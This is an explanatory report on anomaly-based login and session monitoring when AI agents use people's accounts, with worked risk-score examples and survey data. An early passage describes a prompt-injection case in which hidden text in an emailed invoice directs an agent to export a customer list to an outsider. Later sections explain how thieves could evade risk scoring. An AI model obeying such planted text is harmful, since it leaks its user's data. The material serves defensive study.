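# Anomaly-based access control when AI agents act under human users' credentials

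## How an AI agent comes to act under a person's login

With anomaly-based access control, an online service compares new activity on an account with the account's past activity. If the two differ in a suspicious way, the service asks for more proof or refuses entry. Banks, mail providers and employers use these methods to guard against account takeover, in which someone uses an account with stolen credentials or a stolen session. The comparison assumes that only one person uses each account. AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses and carries out actions on other systems, weaken that assumption because people often let agents use their accounts. A bank may then receive requests under one customer's name from both the customer and a program that works much faster and runs on another continent.

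Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorization determines what that party may do. A mail service authenticates a user (here always the human who holds the account) when it checks her password, and authorizes her when it lets her open her own mailbox but not her manager's. In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards, South (2025) argues that when an agent is involved, the service needs to verify both the agent's software and the user, including her intention to hand over particular permissions. Most services today verify only the user. South adds that people direct ordinary software through button clicks and form entries, which leave a clear record of what they wanted. An agent may have only a forwarded email thread with a line of instruction on top, from which it has to infer how much the user meant to allow.

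A credential is what a party presents to prove its identity, such as a password or a cryptographic key. After a user logs in, the site stores a small piece of data called a cookie in her browser. The browser sends the cookie back with every later request, so she does not have to type her password for each page. The session is the period during which the site treats every request from that browser as hers. An access token is a short-lived digital pass that lets its holder call a service. Its scope is the list of actions it permits, which might include reading mail but not sending it.

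Dana, a hypothetical employee, works in Berlin. Her agent files her expenses, reads her mail and exports customer records from her company's sales database. Some days it runs on her laptop as a local agent, which sends requests to sites from the user's own device. On other days it runs as a cloud agent, which sends them from the agent provider's machines, in this case a server in Virginia.

An outsider can also misuse Dana's access without stealing her credentials, by using prompt injection, which is text planted in material an agent reads to make it follow someone else's instructions. A stranger could email Dana an invoice that contains, in white text on a white background, an order to export the customer list and send it to an outside address. If the agent reads the email and obeys, the sales database receives a request with valid credentials from an account authorized to make it. Authentication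 and authorization both work as designed, but they don't prevent the export.

### Four ways to get access

Dana can give her agent access in four ways, which differ in what the service receives and who can end that access.

| How the agent gets access | Network address | Device | Name on the request | Who can withdraw the access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It works in Dana's own browser, where she has already logged in | Dana's home or office in Berlin | Dana's laptop | Dana | Dana, by switching the agent off; the service or her employer, by ending her own session as well |
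| It works in a cloud browser where Dana has logged in | The provider's server in Virginia | The provider's machine | Dana | Dana, the service or her employer, by ending that session; the provider, by deleting the browser |
| It holds Dana's password or a long-lived key | Wherever the agent runs | Whatever machine the agent runs on, often one new to the service | Dana, or the account that owns the key | Dana, the service or an administrator, by changing the password or cancelling the key |
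| It holds an access token | Wherever the agent runs | Usually a program rather than a recognizable browser | Dana, often with an identifier for the application | Dana, the service or an administrator, by revoking her approval |

The simplest route is through Dana's own browser. She can install an extension such as Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, or use a browser with a built-in agent, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas. The agent then clicks and types in pages where she has already logged in, and the browser attaches her cookie to the agent's requests just as it does to hers. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026), which compared seven browsing agents with human users, notes that many agents run in browsers built on Chromium, the code base behind Chrome, so the line of text that identifies the browser to the site is generic. Local agents also send their traffic from residential networks.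 A site that looks only at the network address and that line of text cannot tell such an agent from a person.

This arrangement has no equivalent of a scope. Dana may have asked for one expense report, but the session lets the agent do anything she can do on the site. South makes the more general point that agents operating a visual interface bypass the authorization controls that services have built around their APIs, the interfaces programs normally use to call them.

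Some local agents can act outside the browser. Software developers in particular often run agents under their own laptop accounts, where the agents can open files and run commands with all of the developer's rights. In *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo warn that this combines broad access with impersonation, in which the agent's actions appear to the service as the user's own. They suggest confining the agent to a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can run code but access little else.

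With a cloud browser, Dana logs in through a window onto a remote server in Virginia. The site places its cookie on that server, so the agent can carry on after she shuts her laptop. The site now holds two sessions for Dana and can end the one in Virginia without ending the one in Berlin. This is an improvement on sharing a browser with the agent, provided somebody can tell the two sessions apart. But the provider now keeps a working session to her account on its own machines, and on many sites anyone who copied the cookie could use it until the session ended. The unfamiliar address and device may also raise the login's risk score, which is a service's rating of how far an event departs from the account's history in the way an attack would.

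Some users give the agent their password. NIST calls this a common pattern for both personal and workplace accounts, though it gives no numbers. The agent logs in as Dana would and opens its own session. If the site also requires a code from her phone, she has to pass that on too, and agents have a way to ask for it. The Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting language models to outside tools, has a feature called elicitation that lets an agent ask its user for more information during a task. The protocol warns against using elicitation for sensitive information, but NIST notes that it can still be used to collect credentials.

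A program is more likely to use an API key, a long string of characters that the service issues once and the program sends with every call. According to NIST, the service can't tell from the key who sent the call, since anyone who obtains the key can use it, and the key generally opens the whole interface instead of selected actions. People also leave keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. The key may belong to Dana or to a service account, which an organization sets up for software. Several programs often share one service account, so the service receives the same name from all of them. Cancelling the key is quick, but it cuts off every other program that relies on it, just as changing Dana's password cuts off every other program that uses the password.

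An access token lets Dana authorize the agent without giving it her password. Under OAuth, the usual standard, the agent's software sends Dana to the service's own login page. She logs in, reads a list of the permissions the software requests, and clicks "allow". The service issues an access token, which the agent attaches to each call. The service then checks that the token is still valid and that its scope covers the action. Dana could therefore let her agent read her mail but not delete it, and she could later cancel the approval without changing her password.

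In practice the limits are looser. Scopes are often coarse, so permission to read mail means permission to read all of it. Access tokens expire, but a long task may outlast one, as South points out. Software therefore commonly also holds a refresh token, which lets it obtain new access tokens without asking the user again. Markovic (2026), in *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it*, describes the result in workplaces, using data that the company Nudge Security collected from its customers' systems. An employee's approval stays in force until someone revokes it, often long after the employee has stopped using the tool. An agent may also keep its access when the employee who built it moves to another role.

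Access tokens can also be stolen, and an ordinary one works for anyone who holds it. Markovic recalls that in 2025 attackers stole the OAuth tokens that customers had granted to Drift, Salesloft's AI chat tool, and used them to take data from hundreds of companies' accounts at Salesforce, which hosts customer records. NIST recommends DPoP (Demonstrating Proof-of-Possession), which requires the sender of a token to prove that it also holds a matching cryptographic key, so a stolen token is of little use by itself.

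OAuth lets a service record which application asked for access, and newer tokens can identify both the user and the agent. Many organizations get no benefit from these features. Markovic describes agents that employees build inside project trackers and sales databases. These agents often run on their creator's OAuth approval or API key, and the logs list the employee.

Dana's agent could use three of these arrangements in one day. It might file her expenses in her browser because the expense site has no API, read her mail with an access token, and export customer records from Virginia with a key she created last year. All three services would record the work as Dana's. To stop the agent, her employer would have to find and close each route separately.

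### How often organizations let agents borrow credentials

The available figures come from companies that sell identity products, and they vary with the question asked. The most detailed are in *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026), a report for the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry non-profit. It analyses 228 responses that the Alliance collected online from IT and security professionals in January 2026. Aembit, which sells access management for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questionnaire.

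When asked how their organization typically represents an agent's identity when the agent performs an action, 31% of respondents said that agents operate under a human user's identity. Application or workload identities, which belong to a particular piece of running software, came to 52%, shared or generic service accounts to 43%, and dedicated agent identities to 36%. These shares add up to far more than 100%, so many organizations evidently use several of these methods. The 31% is therefore a share of organizations, not of agents. On a separate question about what determines an agent's access, 23% said that the agent takes on the permissions of the person making the request, and 18% said that it has its own permissions.

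Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026) reports a lower figure than the Alliance's 43%. Okta, another seller of identity products, surveyed 306 chief information security officers and other security executives, and finalized the data in June 2026. It found that 21% of their organizations govern agents' access through shared credentials or through service accounts with broad permissions. Another 20% leave the matter to whichever team deployed the agent. The gap between the 21% and the 43% is probably due more to differences between the surveys than to any change between January and June. Okta asked executives how they govern agents and combined two practices in one answer, while the Alliance asked a broader group of practitioners what identity their agents carry. Okta's result is also a poor guide to the United States, because only 14% of its respondents work there, while a third were in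 the United Kingdom and a quarter in Japan.

Two further surveys differ on how often agents use shared credentials. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Securing Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), commissioned by the identity company Strata, lists static API keys, usernames with passwords, and shared service accounts as the most common ways for agents to authenticate. A survey of 202 IT and security leaders by Cequence Security and Enterprise Management Associates, described in TechFinitive's *Enterprises left exposed by AI agent access, study finds*, found far fewer organizations that admit to shared or inherited credentials. But according to SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise*, a sizeable group of those respondents said they require separate identities for agents without enforcing the rule consistently, so some of their agents may well share credentials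 too. The practice seems common in large workplaces, but these surveys don't support a single figure for how common.

An agent's access is also harder to revoke when the agent uses a person's identity. In Baron's survey, 49% of respondents said they would limit an agent's access by disabling the identity it uses, but if the agent works as Dana, this locks Dana out too. Another 42% would shut down the computing environment in which the agent runs, which does not disable a key or token that someone has copied elsewhere, and 7% reported no clear means of revocation. A third did not know how often their organization replaces agents' credentials. Among executives in Okta's survey, 55% said they could revoke an agent's access within hours of a breach, but an agent can export a customer database much faster than that.

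None of these surveys covers people who use agents with their personal bank, shopping or email accounts. NIST considers that setting the harder one, because a business has little or no control over a customer's agent and may struggle to tell the agent from the customer once they share a password. NIST expects people to keep sharing passwords with agents until the secure method is also the easy one.

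## How risk-based authentication scores a login

Someone who enters the correct password may not be the account holder. Attackers collect passwords leaked from one site and try them automatically on others. Risk-based authentication, the form of anomaly-based access control that services use at login, defends against this. Dana would need only her password to log in from her laptop in Berlin, but the service might also ask for a code from her phone if her password is entered on a new device in another country.

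The stricter alternative is two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof at every login. Few people turn it on. *Pump Up Password Security!* (Wiefling, Jørgensen and colleagues, 2022) cites adoption rates of 2.5% at Twitter and about 4% at Facebook. Occasional checks seem to bother people less. In *Verify It's You*, a study of 65 participants, Wiefling, Dürmuth and Lo Iacono found that users consider risk-based checks more usable than equivalent two-factor logins.

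### What the service compares

When Dana submits her password, the service also receives her IP address, which it can use to look up her country and network operator. Her browser sends a user agent string, a line of text that names the browser, the operating system and their versions. The service also records the time. Each of these items is called a feature. After a successful login, the service adds the feature values to the account's history, which is the baseline for the next login.

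Adding more features does not always improve a risk score. *What's in Score for Website Users* (Wiefling, Dürmuth and Lo Iacono, 2021) studied 247 features collected from students who used an e-learning site. Only the IP address worked well enough to use alone. Seven other features that the server can observe directly, such as the hour of the login, were useful in combination with it. Another 27, including screen size, also helped, but an attacker can forge them because they come from the user's browser.

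One of the seven, round-trip time, was new. The server sends the browser a small message and measures how long the reply takes. An attacker abroad can easily rent an IP address in Berlin, but the reply still has to travel from the attacker's machine, so faking a short round trip requires a device near the victim.

### The formula

Freeman, Jain and colleagues (2016) described the best-known public method in *Who Are You?*, and built and tested it on login records from LinkedIn. Google, Amazon and LinkedIn probably use some version of it. Researchers inferred this by logging in to test accounts under different conditions and watching how the services reacted, though *Privacy Considerations for Risk-Based Authentication Systems* (2023) treats it as known.

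The service wants to know how much more probable a login would be if it came from an attacker than if it came from Dana. It can estimate Dana's side from her history. The attacker's side is harder, because most services have few confirmed attacks to learn from. Freeman and colleagues get around this by assuming that an attacker who has Dana's password knows nothing else about her. Such an attacker will turn up with the addresses and browsers that are common among users in general, so the service can use everyone's logins as a stand-in for the attacker's. In the simplified form that later studies use, the risk score S for a login is:

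S = p(x₁)/p(x₁|u, legit) × p(x₂)/p(x₂|u, legit) × … × p(u|attack)/p(u|legit)

The vertical bar means "given", and the terms are as follows:

- u is the account, and x₁, x₂ and so on are the login's feature values, such as one particular IP address.
- p(x₁) is the share of all logins on the service that had this value.
- p(x₁|u, legit) is the share of this user's own legitimate logins that had it.
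- p(u|attack) is the probability that an attack, if one happens, targets this account. A service with no better information assumes that every account is equally likely to be the target, which gives one divided by the number of accounts.
- p(u|legit) is the share of all legitimate logins that belong to this user.

A value that is rare in general but usual for Dana, such as her home address, makes the score much smaller, while one that is common in general but new for her makes it larger. The last fraction lowers the score for people who log in often, because any given login to a busy account is more likely to be the owner's.

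The formula fails when Dana logs in from an address she has never used, because that address's share of her logins is zero and the service can't divide by zero. Freeman and colleagues therefore use smoothing, which moves a little probability from the values in her history to values she has not used yet.

### One login by hand

Suppose the expense service has 100,000 accounts and a record of one million logins, 40 of which are Dana's. She now logs in from her home address, as she did for 30 of those logins, with the browser she used for all 40. For smoothing, the service allows for ten unseen values of each feature, so it divides her counts by 50 instead of 40.

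Her home address appears in 60 of the million logins, because a flatmate uses the service too. The address fraction is 0.00006 divided by 30/50, which is 0.0001. Her browser version accounts for 4% of all logins, so the browser fraction is 0.04 divided by 40/50, which is 0.05. The last fraction is 1/100,000 divided by 40/1,000,000, which is 0.25. Multiplying the three fractions gives a score of 0.00000125.

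The table compares this with two other logins to Dana's account. In both, the address is new to her and accounts for 200 of the million logins. Smoothing gives a new value a share of 1/50, or 0.02.

| Login | Address fraction | Browser fraction | Account fraction | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana at home, usual browser | 0.00006 ÷ 0.6 = 0.0001 | 0.04 ÷ 0.8 = 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.00000125 |
| Dana in a Berlin café, usual browser | 0.0002 ÷ 0.02 = 0.01 | 0.04 ÷ 0.8 = 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.000125 |
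| A stranger abroad, popular browser that Dana has never used | 0.0002 ÷ 0.02 = 0.01 | 0.08 ÷ 0.02 = 4 | 0.25 | 0.01 |

The café login scores 100 times as high as the login from home, and the stranger's scores 8,000 times as high. The derivation drops some constants, so a score is not the probability of an attack and is only meaningful when compared with other scores from the same service.

Real systems are more refined than the example, which treats a new address in Berlin the same as a new address abroad. Freeman and colleagues give a new address more probability if Dana has used the same network operator or country before. Their first version barely penalized a login from a new country, and it caught 43% of account takeovers. After they changed how many unseen addresses the model assumes for each network and country, it caught 88%. Both versions flagged a tenth of legitimate logins.

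Features can also carry different weights. With a tenth of legitimate logins flagged, the best smoothing method caught 44% of takeovers when it used only the address, 47% when it used only the browser, and 75% when it used both. The researchers raised that to 89% by using known attacks to set the weights.

### Where to set the threshold

The service compares the score with two thresholds. It lets the user in if the score is below the lower one and refuses entry, even with the right password, if the score is above the upper one. If the score is in between, the service asks for more proof, such as a code sent by text message or a click on an emailed link. Some services use a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to tell people from bots, but this doesn't stop a human attacker.

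Suppose the expense service asks for a code when a login scores above 0.001 and refuses entry above 0.1. Dana gets in from home and from the café without a code, and the stranger has to produce one. Now suppose a more careful attacker copies Dana's user agent string and rents an IP address in Berlin that is as rare as the café's. That login scores 0.000125, the same as Dana's from the café, so the attacker gets in too. The service could catch this attacker by lowering its code threshold to 0.0001, but it would then interrupt Dana in the café as well, because no threshold on these two features can separate two logins with the same score.

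The LinkedIn data show the same problem on a larger scale. Freeman and colleagues built the histories from six months of logins in 2014 and tested the method on about 300,000 legitimate logins and two sets of attacks from the following six months. A simple rule that flags any login from a country new to the account would have stopped 99% of one large botnet attack, but it would have flagged only about 7% of the accounts that LinkedIn's security team had confirmed as compromised. The 7% figure somewhat understates the rule's usefulness, because LinkedIn's defences already checked the country and these attackers had got past them. The full method caught 77% of the compromised accounts and 95% of the botnet's attempts, while flagging 10% of legitimate logins. The researchers call the 10% figure arbitrary, and a service that needed to flag fewer legitimate logins would catch fewer attackers.

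They also simulated an attacker who had learned the victim's browser and country by luring the victim to a fake login page (phishing). The method caught 74% of these attempts. Most of that success came from an extra reputation term in the original formula, which multiplies each feature's fraction by an estimate of how often that address or browser is involved in abuse. When the researchers set this term to the same value for everyone, detection fell to 19%.

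### The Telenor study

The largest published measurement of the method is Wiefling and colleagues' 2022 study of a login service run by the Norwegian telecoms company Telenor. It covers 3.3 million users and 31.3 million login attempts, 12.5 million of them successful, between February 2020 and February 2021. Customers used the service to access their bills and cloud storage, among other things. Most users logged in rarely, with a mean of 3.8 logins each and a median of two.

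The researchers replayed the legitimate logins in order and calculated the score that each would have received at the time. They then tested four kinds of attacker, all of whom already have the victim's password:

- The naive attacker uses an address from anywhere in the world.
- The VPN attacker knows the victim's country and uses an address there, along with a popular browser. (A VPN routes a user's traffic through another machine, so that sites see that machine's address.)
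- The targeted attacker also chooses addresses and browsers that the victim would be likely to use.
- The very targeted attacker is a replay of 87 real account takeovers that Telenor's security team had identified.

For each attacker, the researchers set the threshold to block a chosen share of attacks and counted how often it would have interrupted legitimate users with an extra check. The table gives the median number of logins per extra check for users with 12 logins in their history.

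| Share of attacks blocked | Naive attacker | VPN attacker | Targeted attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 2 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 99.5% | 4 | 3 | 2.4 |
| 99% | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 98% | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| 95% | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| 90% | No checks | 12 | 12 |

The service would have to interrupt the typical user in this group three times in 12 logins to block 99% of targeted attackers, and eight times to block 99.9%. The study counts an attack as blocked if its score is above the threshold, which assumes that the attacker can't pass the check that follows.

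Wiefling and colleagues conclude that risk-based authentication rarely asks for more proof in practice, which describes frequent users better than the average Telenor customer. For a user with four previous logins, blocking 99% of VPN or targeted attackers meant a check at every second login. At the same level of protection, the typical daily user faced a check every fourth login, and people who logged in weekly or less faced one almost every time. Browsers update and IP addresses change between visits, so an infrequent user looks less familiar at each return. The researchers suggest that a site with mostly infrequent users should accept a lower level of protection. For people who log in less than monthly to have about the same experience as daily users, Telenor would have had to lower its target from blocking 99.5% of targeted attackers to blocking 97%.

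The real takeovers were much harder to catch than the simulated attacks. With a check every sixth login, the method caught 68 of the 87 (78%). Catching four more would have meant interrupting legitimate users at more than half of their logins. Such attacks seem to be uncommon, though, since about 97% of the attacks the researchers identified came from a different country than the victim's, and those are the easiest to stop.

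The method needs little history for each user. The researchers considered a history long enough once the median user faced a check at fewer than half of all logins. Four earlier logins were enough when the system was set to block 99.5% of naive attackers or 99% of VPN attackers, and eight were enough when it was set to block 99.5% of targeted attackers. The service also needs a record of all users' logins to measure how common each value is. The researchers recommend keeping six to 12 months of this record to stop targeted attackers.

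The method did better in their 2021 study of the e-learning site, which followed 780 medical students, most of them in the same city, through 9,555 logins over almost two years. After one earlier login, it could block more than 99.45% of targeted attackers while asking the median student for more proof at fewer than half of logins. With 12 logins in the history, blocking 99% of targeted attackers required one check every 12 logins, compared with one every four at Telenor. The students logged in more often than Telenor's customers, which probably explains part of the difference. The larger Telenor study is the better guide for a service used by a wide range of people.

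Both studies also tested a simpler method that only counts how many features exactly match the user's history. This method was very sensitive to the threshold. On the e-learning site, a tiny change in the threshold cut the share of targeted attackers blocked from 98% to 75%. The Freeman formula produces finer-grained scores, so an administrator can adjust the threshold with less risk of a sudden drop in protection.

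Adding information about which addresses and browsers attackers use greatly improved detection at LinkedIn, but at Telenor it made attackers harder to distinguish from users. LinkedIn took this information from a reputation system built from abuse across its whole site, while the Telenor researchers counted how often each address or browser appeared in failed logins. Attackers often choose popular browsers, so this count penalized the many ordinary people who use the same ones. Good reputation data is probably worth having, but a simple count of failed logins is a poor substitute.

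### What later work adds

Later research has extended the method more than it has revised these numbers. *Risk-Based Authentication for OpenStack* (2023) describes a working version for OpenStack, an open-source cloud platform, and confirms that it calculates the same scores as a public reference implementation. *Towards a Risk-Cost Model for Financial Adaptive Authentication* (2026) proposes replacing the comparison of a score with a fixed threshold. A bank would instead estimate the probability that the person logging in is an impostor, then accept, challenge or reject the login, whichever has the lowest expected cost in fraud, inconvenience and lost privacy. If that probability is 1%, the expected loss from letting the person in is 20 cents for an account holding €20 and €500 for one holding €50,000, so a bank could reasonably ask for a code only in the second case.

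Tests of live services have produced less impressive results than tests on recorded logins. *A Study of Multi-Factor and Risk-Based Authentication Availability* (Gavazzi, Williams et al., 2023) examined 208 popular sites and found that only 22% blocked an obvious attempt to hijack an account. The figure rises to 73% if users log in through a provider such as Google wherever a site allows it, because the provider then checks the login.

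Makowski and Pöhn (2023), in *Evaluation of Real-World Risk-Based Authentication at Online Services Revisited*, tested 14 accounts at Google, Amazon and Facebook, mostly in late 2022. Many changes, such as a different browser language, rarely triggered a check. Google did react when an account logged in from two countries in less time than anyone could travel between them, but mainly for accounts that had required a phone number at sign-up. When Amazon reacted, it typically asked for the password again and showed a CAPTCHA, which would not stop a person who had stolen the password. The details may not generalize from so few accounts, but they suggest that large companies use rules that go well beyond the published formula.

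None of these works repeats the Telenor measurement on another large service, so the figures from 2020 and 2021 remain the best available. However, they cover logins from before people began letting browsing agents use their accounts.

### Monitoring after the login

A risk score at login assesses only the login itself. Someone who later steals Dana's session cookie or access token doesn't need to enter a password, and an employee who decides to steal data logs in normally. Companies therefore also monitor what accounts do during a session. NIST's *Change Log* for its digital identity guidelines lists a new section on session monitoring, also called continuous authentication. *SoK* (2025), a review of work on mobile devices, found continuous authentication in 62% of the papers it covered.

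Microsoft, whose identity service many employers use, publishes a list of the patterns it looks for. Its impossible-travel rule compares the distance between two activities on one account with the time between them. Suppose Dana's account opens a file from Berlin at 9:00 and another from Virginia at 9:20. She would have had to travel about 6,700 kilometres at some 20,000 kilometres an hour. Microsoft treats this as a sign that two people may be using the same credentials, although a cloud agent working for Dana would produce the same pattern.

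Atypical travel is a related rule that also considers the user's habits. It looks for two logins from distant places, at least one of which may be unusual for that person. It ignores VPNs it recognizes and places where colleagues regularly log in. It first learns a new user's normal behavior over 14 days or ten logins, whichever comes first.

Another detection, for anomalous tokens, raises an alert if a session or refresh token has an unusual lifetime or is used from an unfamiliar location, which may mean that someone has copied it. Microsoft says that this detection has historically produced more false alerts than others. It says that recent changes have reduced the number, but that low-risk and medium-risk alerts are still more likely than usual to be false.

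Microsoft's check for unfamiliar login properties runs in real time, so an employer can use it to require more proof of identity before letting someone in. The two travel rules run offline, after the login. They can prompt an investigation or lead the employer to end a session, but they can't prevent the login that triggered them.

Behaviour analytics also keeps a baseline of each employee's activity, including the apps and files the employee uses. According to Microsoft's *Detect Threats*, the company's system spends its first seven days learning which addresses, devices, locations and apps people use, and then compares new activity with that baseline on more than 30 indicators. One alert is triggered when an employee opens many more files than they usually do and some of the files may be sensitive. If Dana normally opens 20 customer files a day and her account opens 3,000 in an afternoon,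 the security team might receive an alert even though her permissions cover every file.

### Why these systems raise so many false alarms

The main problem is that account takeovers are rare. Telenor recorded 12.5 million successful logins and identified 87 of them as takeovers. A detector that wrongly flagged just 1% of legitimate logins would have produced about 125,000 false alarms, or more than 1,400 for every known takeover. This may be tolerable at login, where a false alarm means a user spends a few seconds entering a code. After login, an alert often goes to an analyst, who may need several minutes or longer to investigate it, so the same error rate can make a detector useless.

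Location is also a weak clue. An IP address shows where traffic enters the public internet, which may be far from the person who sent it. If Dana turns on a VPN with a server in New York, she appears to cross the Atlantic in a second. Microsoft advises employers to register the addresses of their own VPNs so that the travel rules can ignore them. But someone has to keep the list up to date, and it doesn't cover a VPN that an employee installs privately.

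Some false alarms arose because the impossible-travel rule counted failed logins. An attacker in Brazil who guessed Dana's password wrong could make it look as though she had been there. Microsoft reports that excluding failed logins, ignoring VPNs and making other changes cut false positives by almost 75%. It does not give the original number, so it is hard to say how many remain. Ignoring VPNs can also cause the rule to miss attacks, since an attacker can use one.

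A deeper problem with baselines of behaviour is that people often have good reasons to do something unusual. Dana might export the whole customer list because her company is changing databases, and the export would look much like a theft. Ciocarlie, Grosse and colleagues (2026), in *Rising From the Ashes*, argue that telling legitimate activity from malicious activity requires knowing the employee's role, the current task and the wider organization, which the activity record alone doesn't show. Each person's normal behaviour also changes over time, so analysts have to keep adjusting the models, and a model trained at one company rarely works at another. They write that the result is far more false positives than analysts can review.

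Microsoft has abandoned some of its own alerts for this reason. In 2024 it retired one described in its *Cloud Discovery anomaly detection policy*, citing a high rate of false positives and little benefit to security. In late 2025 it announced that it would replace an alert about an employee's suspicious file access with narrower ones. One of these checks for further evidence, such as an untrusted network operator and an address with a record of malicious use. This should spare analysts many pointless investigations, but an employee who steals files from her usual laptop on her usual network leaves no such evidence.

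## What an agent's activity does to its user's risk score

Risk-based authentication assumes that one person uses the account, that this person is in one place and works at human speed, and that unusual activity is probably unauthorized. These assumptions were never quite true, since people share passwords, VPNs make them appear to be on other continents, and most alarms are false. They were still accurate enough for the method to be useful, but Dana's agent can make all three false in one morning.

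### Two places at once

At 9:00 Dana logs in to the sales database from Berlin. At 9:05 her cloud agent logs in from Virginia with the same password. To make both logins, one person would have had to travel at about 80,000 kilometres an hour.

Elastic's *Microsoft Entra ID Impossible Travel Sign-in*, a detection rule for companies that use Microsoft's login service, raises an alert at a hundredth of that speed. It looks for two successful logins to one account within 90 minutes, at least 500 kilometres apart, that imply a speed of 800 kilometres an hour or more. Elastic reasons that legitimate users log in from one location at a time, so the cause must be either a VPN or a compromised account.

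An analyst who followed Elastic's instructions would find more apparent evidence against Dana's agent. Elastic calls logins from rented servers highly suspicious, because ordinary users rarely connect through them. It also says that an intruder's browser and operating system almost always differ from the user's. A cloud agent fits both descriptions. If the pattern is unexpected, Elastic recommends immediately revoking the user's refresh tokens, forcing a new login and resetting the password. These steps would stop the agent and interrupt Dana's own work. The instructions also include asking the user whether the logins are hers, which would clear up Dana's case if the analyst asks before acting.

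Whether the alert appears depends on how the agent got its access. Elastic's rule counts only interactive logins, in which someone enters credentials. It excludes automatic token renewals, which often pass through cloud data centres far from the user, so an agent in Virginia that works with a refresh token would not trigger it. Microsoft does check automatic logins for unfamiliar properties, so it could flag the same agent. It says that such a detection deserves extra scrutiny because someone may be using a stolen token.

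Agents that log in interactively from the cloud are now ordinary consumer products. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in* dates the change at OpenAI to 25 August 2026. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, the user types her username, password and any security code into a form that passes them directly to a remote browser. The site then receives a correct password and code from an unfamiliar machine, as it would from a successful phisher.

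An agent's speed can also make its user look suspicious. *Beyond Zero* (2026), a proposal for company security systems, gives the example of an administrator whose account attempts many operations in rapid succession, which suggests that an agent is helping. Shortly before, the administrator had been looking up basic facts that any experienced colleague would know. The proposed system would block the high-risk operation until the administrator touched a physical security key. That is a sensible precaution against someone who has stolen the account, but a new administrator with an agent might well behave the same way.

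### How the agent's logins enter Dana's history

The formula from the previous section divides a network's share of all logins by its share of Dana's own. The numbers here are illustrative, and the network is the only feature. Dana's home network accounts for 5% of all logins to the service, and the agent's cloud network for 2%. Dana has logged in 40 times, always from home, and the service assigns a probability of 0.001 to any network she has not used.

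| Agent logins added to Dana's 40 | Score of a login from home | Score of a login from the cloud network |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 ÷ 1 = 0.05 | 0.02 ÷ 0.001 = 20 |
| 1 | 0.05 ÷ 40/41 = 0.051 | 0.02 ÷ 1/41 = 0.82 |
| 16 | 0.05 ÷ 40/56 = 0.07 | 0.02 ÷ 16/56 = 0.07 |
| 40 | 0.05 ÷ 1/2 = 0.10 | 0.02 ÷ 1/2 = 0.04 |

The agent's first login from the cloud scores 400 times as high as Dana's from home, so the service asks for a code. Dana supplies it, and the service records the login as legitimate. This removes most of the protection, because the next cloud login scores 0.82 instead of 20. After 16 agent logins, logins from the two networks score the same, and once the agent accounts for half the login history, cloud logins score lower than logins from Dana's home.

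A thief who rents a server from the same provider also benefits from the lower score. The thief's login would have scored 20 before Dana had an agent. It now scores 0.04, while Dana's own login from home scores 0.10, so any threshold that lets her in without a code also lets the thief in. The agent thus caused a false alarm at first and may later cause the system to miss a takeover.

When the history is split evenly, the network that is rarer among all users scores lower, so the reversal depends on how common each network is. If the provider carried 10% of all logins, the thief would score 0.20, which is above Dana's score at home but far below the 100 that the same login would have scored without the agent.

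Real systems also check more than the network. Wiefling and colleagues gave the exact address 60% of the weight in their address score, the network operator 30% and the country 10%. A thief on another machine at the agent's provider would match the operator and perhaps the country, but not the address. A service could use the reputation term in the original formula to penalize cloud networks with a record of abuse, but this would raise the thief's and the agent's risk scores by the same factor.

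The history counts logins, not requests, so how quickly an agent fills it depends on how often the agent logs in. OpenAI's cloud browser reuses a session until it expires, so it might log in only occasionally. If an agent logs in again for each task, its logins could outnumber Dana's within days.

Combining features does not fully solve the problem, because the formula scores each one separately. Freeman and colleagues chose this approach because even a legitimate user rarely repeats the same pairing of address and browser, which leaves too little data to score pairs. Suppose half of Dana's logins combine her home network with her own browser, and the other half combine the cloud network with the agent's browser. A login from the cloud network with Dana's browser has never happened, but the formula still scores it as familiar because each value appears in half of her history. Scoring features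 separately did little harm when one person used the account, but when an agent uses it too, a thief can look familiar by combining one party's network with the other's browser.

Frequent agent logins also raise p(u|legit), the account's share of all legitimate logins, which is the denominator of the formula's last fraction. In the earlier worked example, this fraction was 0.25 with Dana's 40 logins. If her agent adds 360 more, the fraction falls to about 0.025. By itself, that cuts the score of every login to her account, including a thief's, to about a tenth of what it was.

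Smoothing partly offsets this. In that example's simple version, a longer history makes each unseen value less probable, so the probability of a new address drops from 1/50 to 1/410. For a login with one unfamiliar feature, the two effects nearly cancel. For a stranger with an unfamiliar address and browser, the score rises. Only a login that resembles Dana's or her agent's gets the full reduction in score, which again helps the thief on the agent's cloud network.

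Wiefling and colleagues found that the scores of both users and attackers fell as histories grew. They proposed a threshold that falls as the history gets longer. In their test, it blocked more than 99.5% of attackers while checking the median user at no more than half of logins. However, they fitted the threshold to Telenor's customers, most of whom logged in rarely. An agent could give Dana a far longer history than her own logins would, and she would then face a stricter threshold whenever she logged in from somewhere new.

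Things are no better if Dana has the agent from her first day at work. Microsoft turns off its check for unfamiliar login properties while it learns a new user's habits, which takes at least five days, and it can do so again after a long period of inactivity. If the agent is active during that time, the system learns the agent's network and browser as Dana's. Once enough of her colleagues use agents that run in Virginia, Microsoft's atypical-travel rule may also treat Virginia as a regular company location and ignore sign-ins from there, even for an employee who has no agent.

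All of these effects come from keeping one history for both the user and the agent. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites a finding that only 21.9% of organizations treat agents as separate parties.

### More alarms for the same number of thieves

Even without agents, a flagged login is usually legitimate. Suppose a service has 100,000 logins a day, 10 of them by thieves, and a detector that catches every thief but also flags 2% of legitimate logins. Now suppose agents come to make 20% of all logins and trigger the location rule half the time. These numbers are again illustrative.

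| | Before agents | After agents |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate logins by people | 99,990 | 79,990 |
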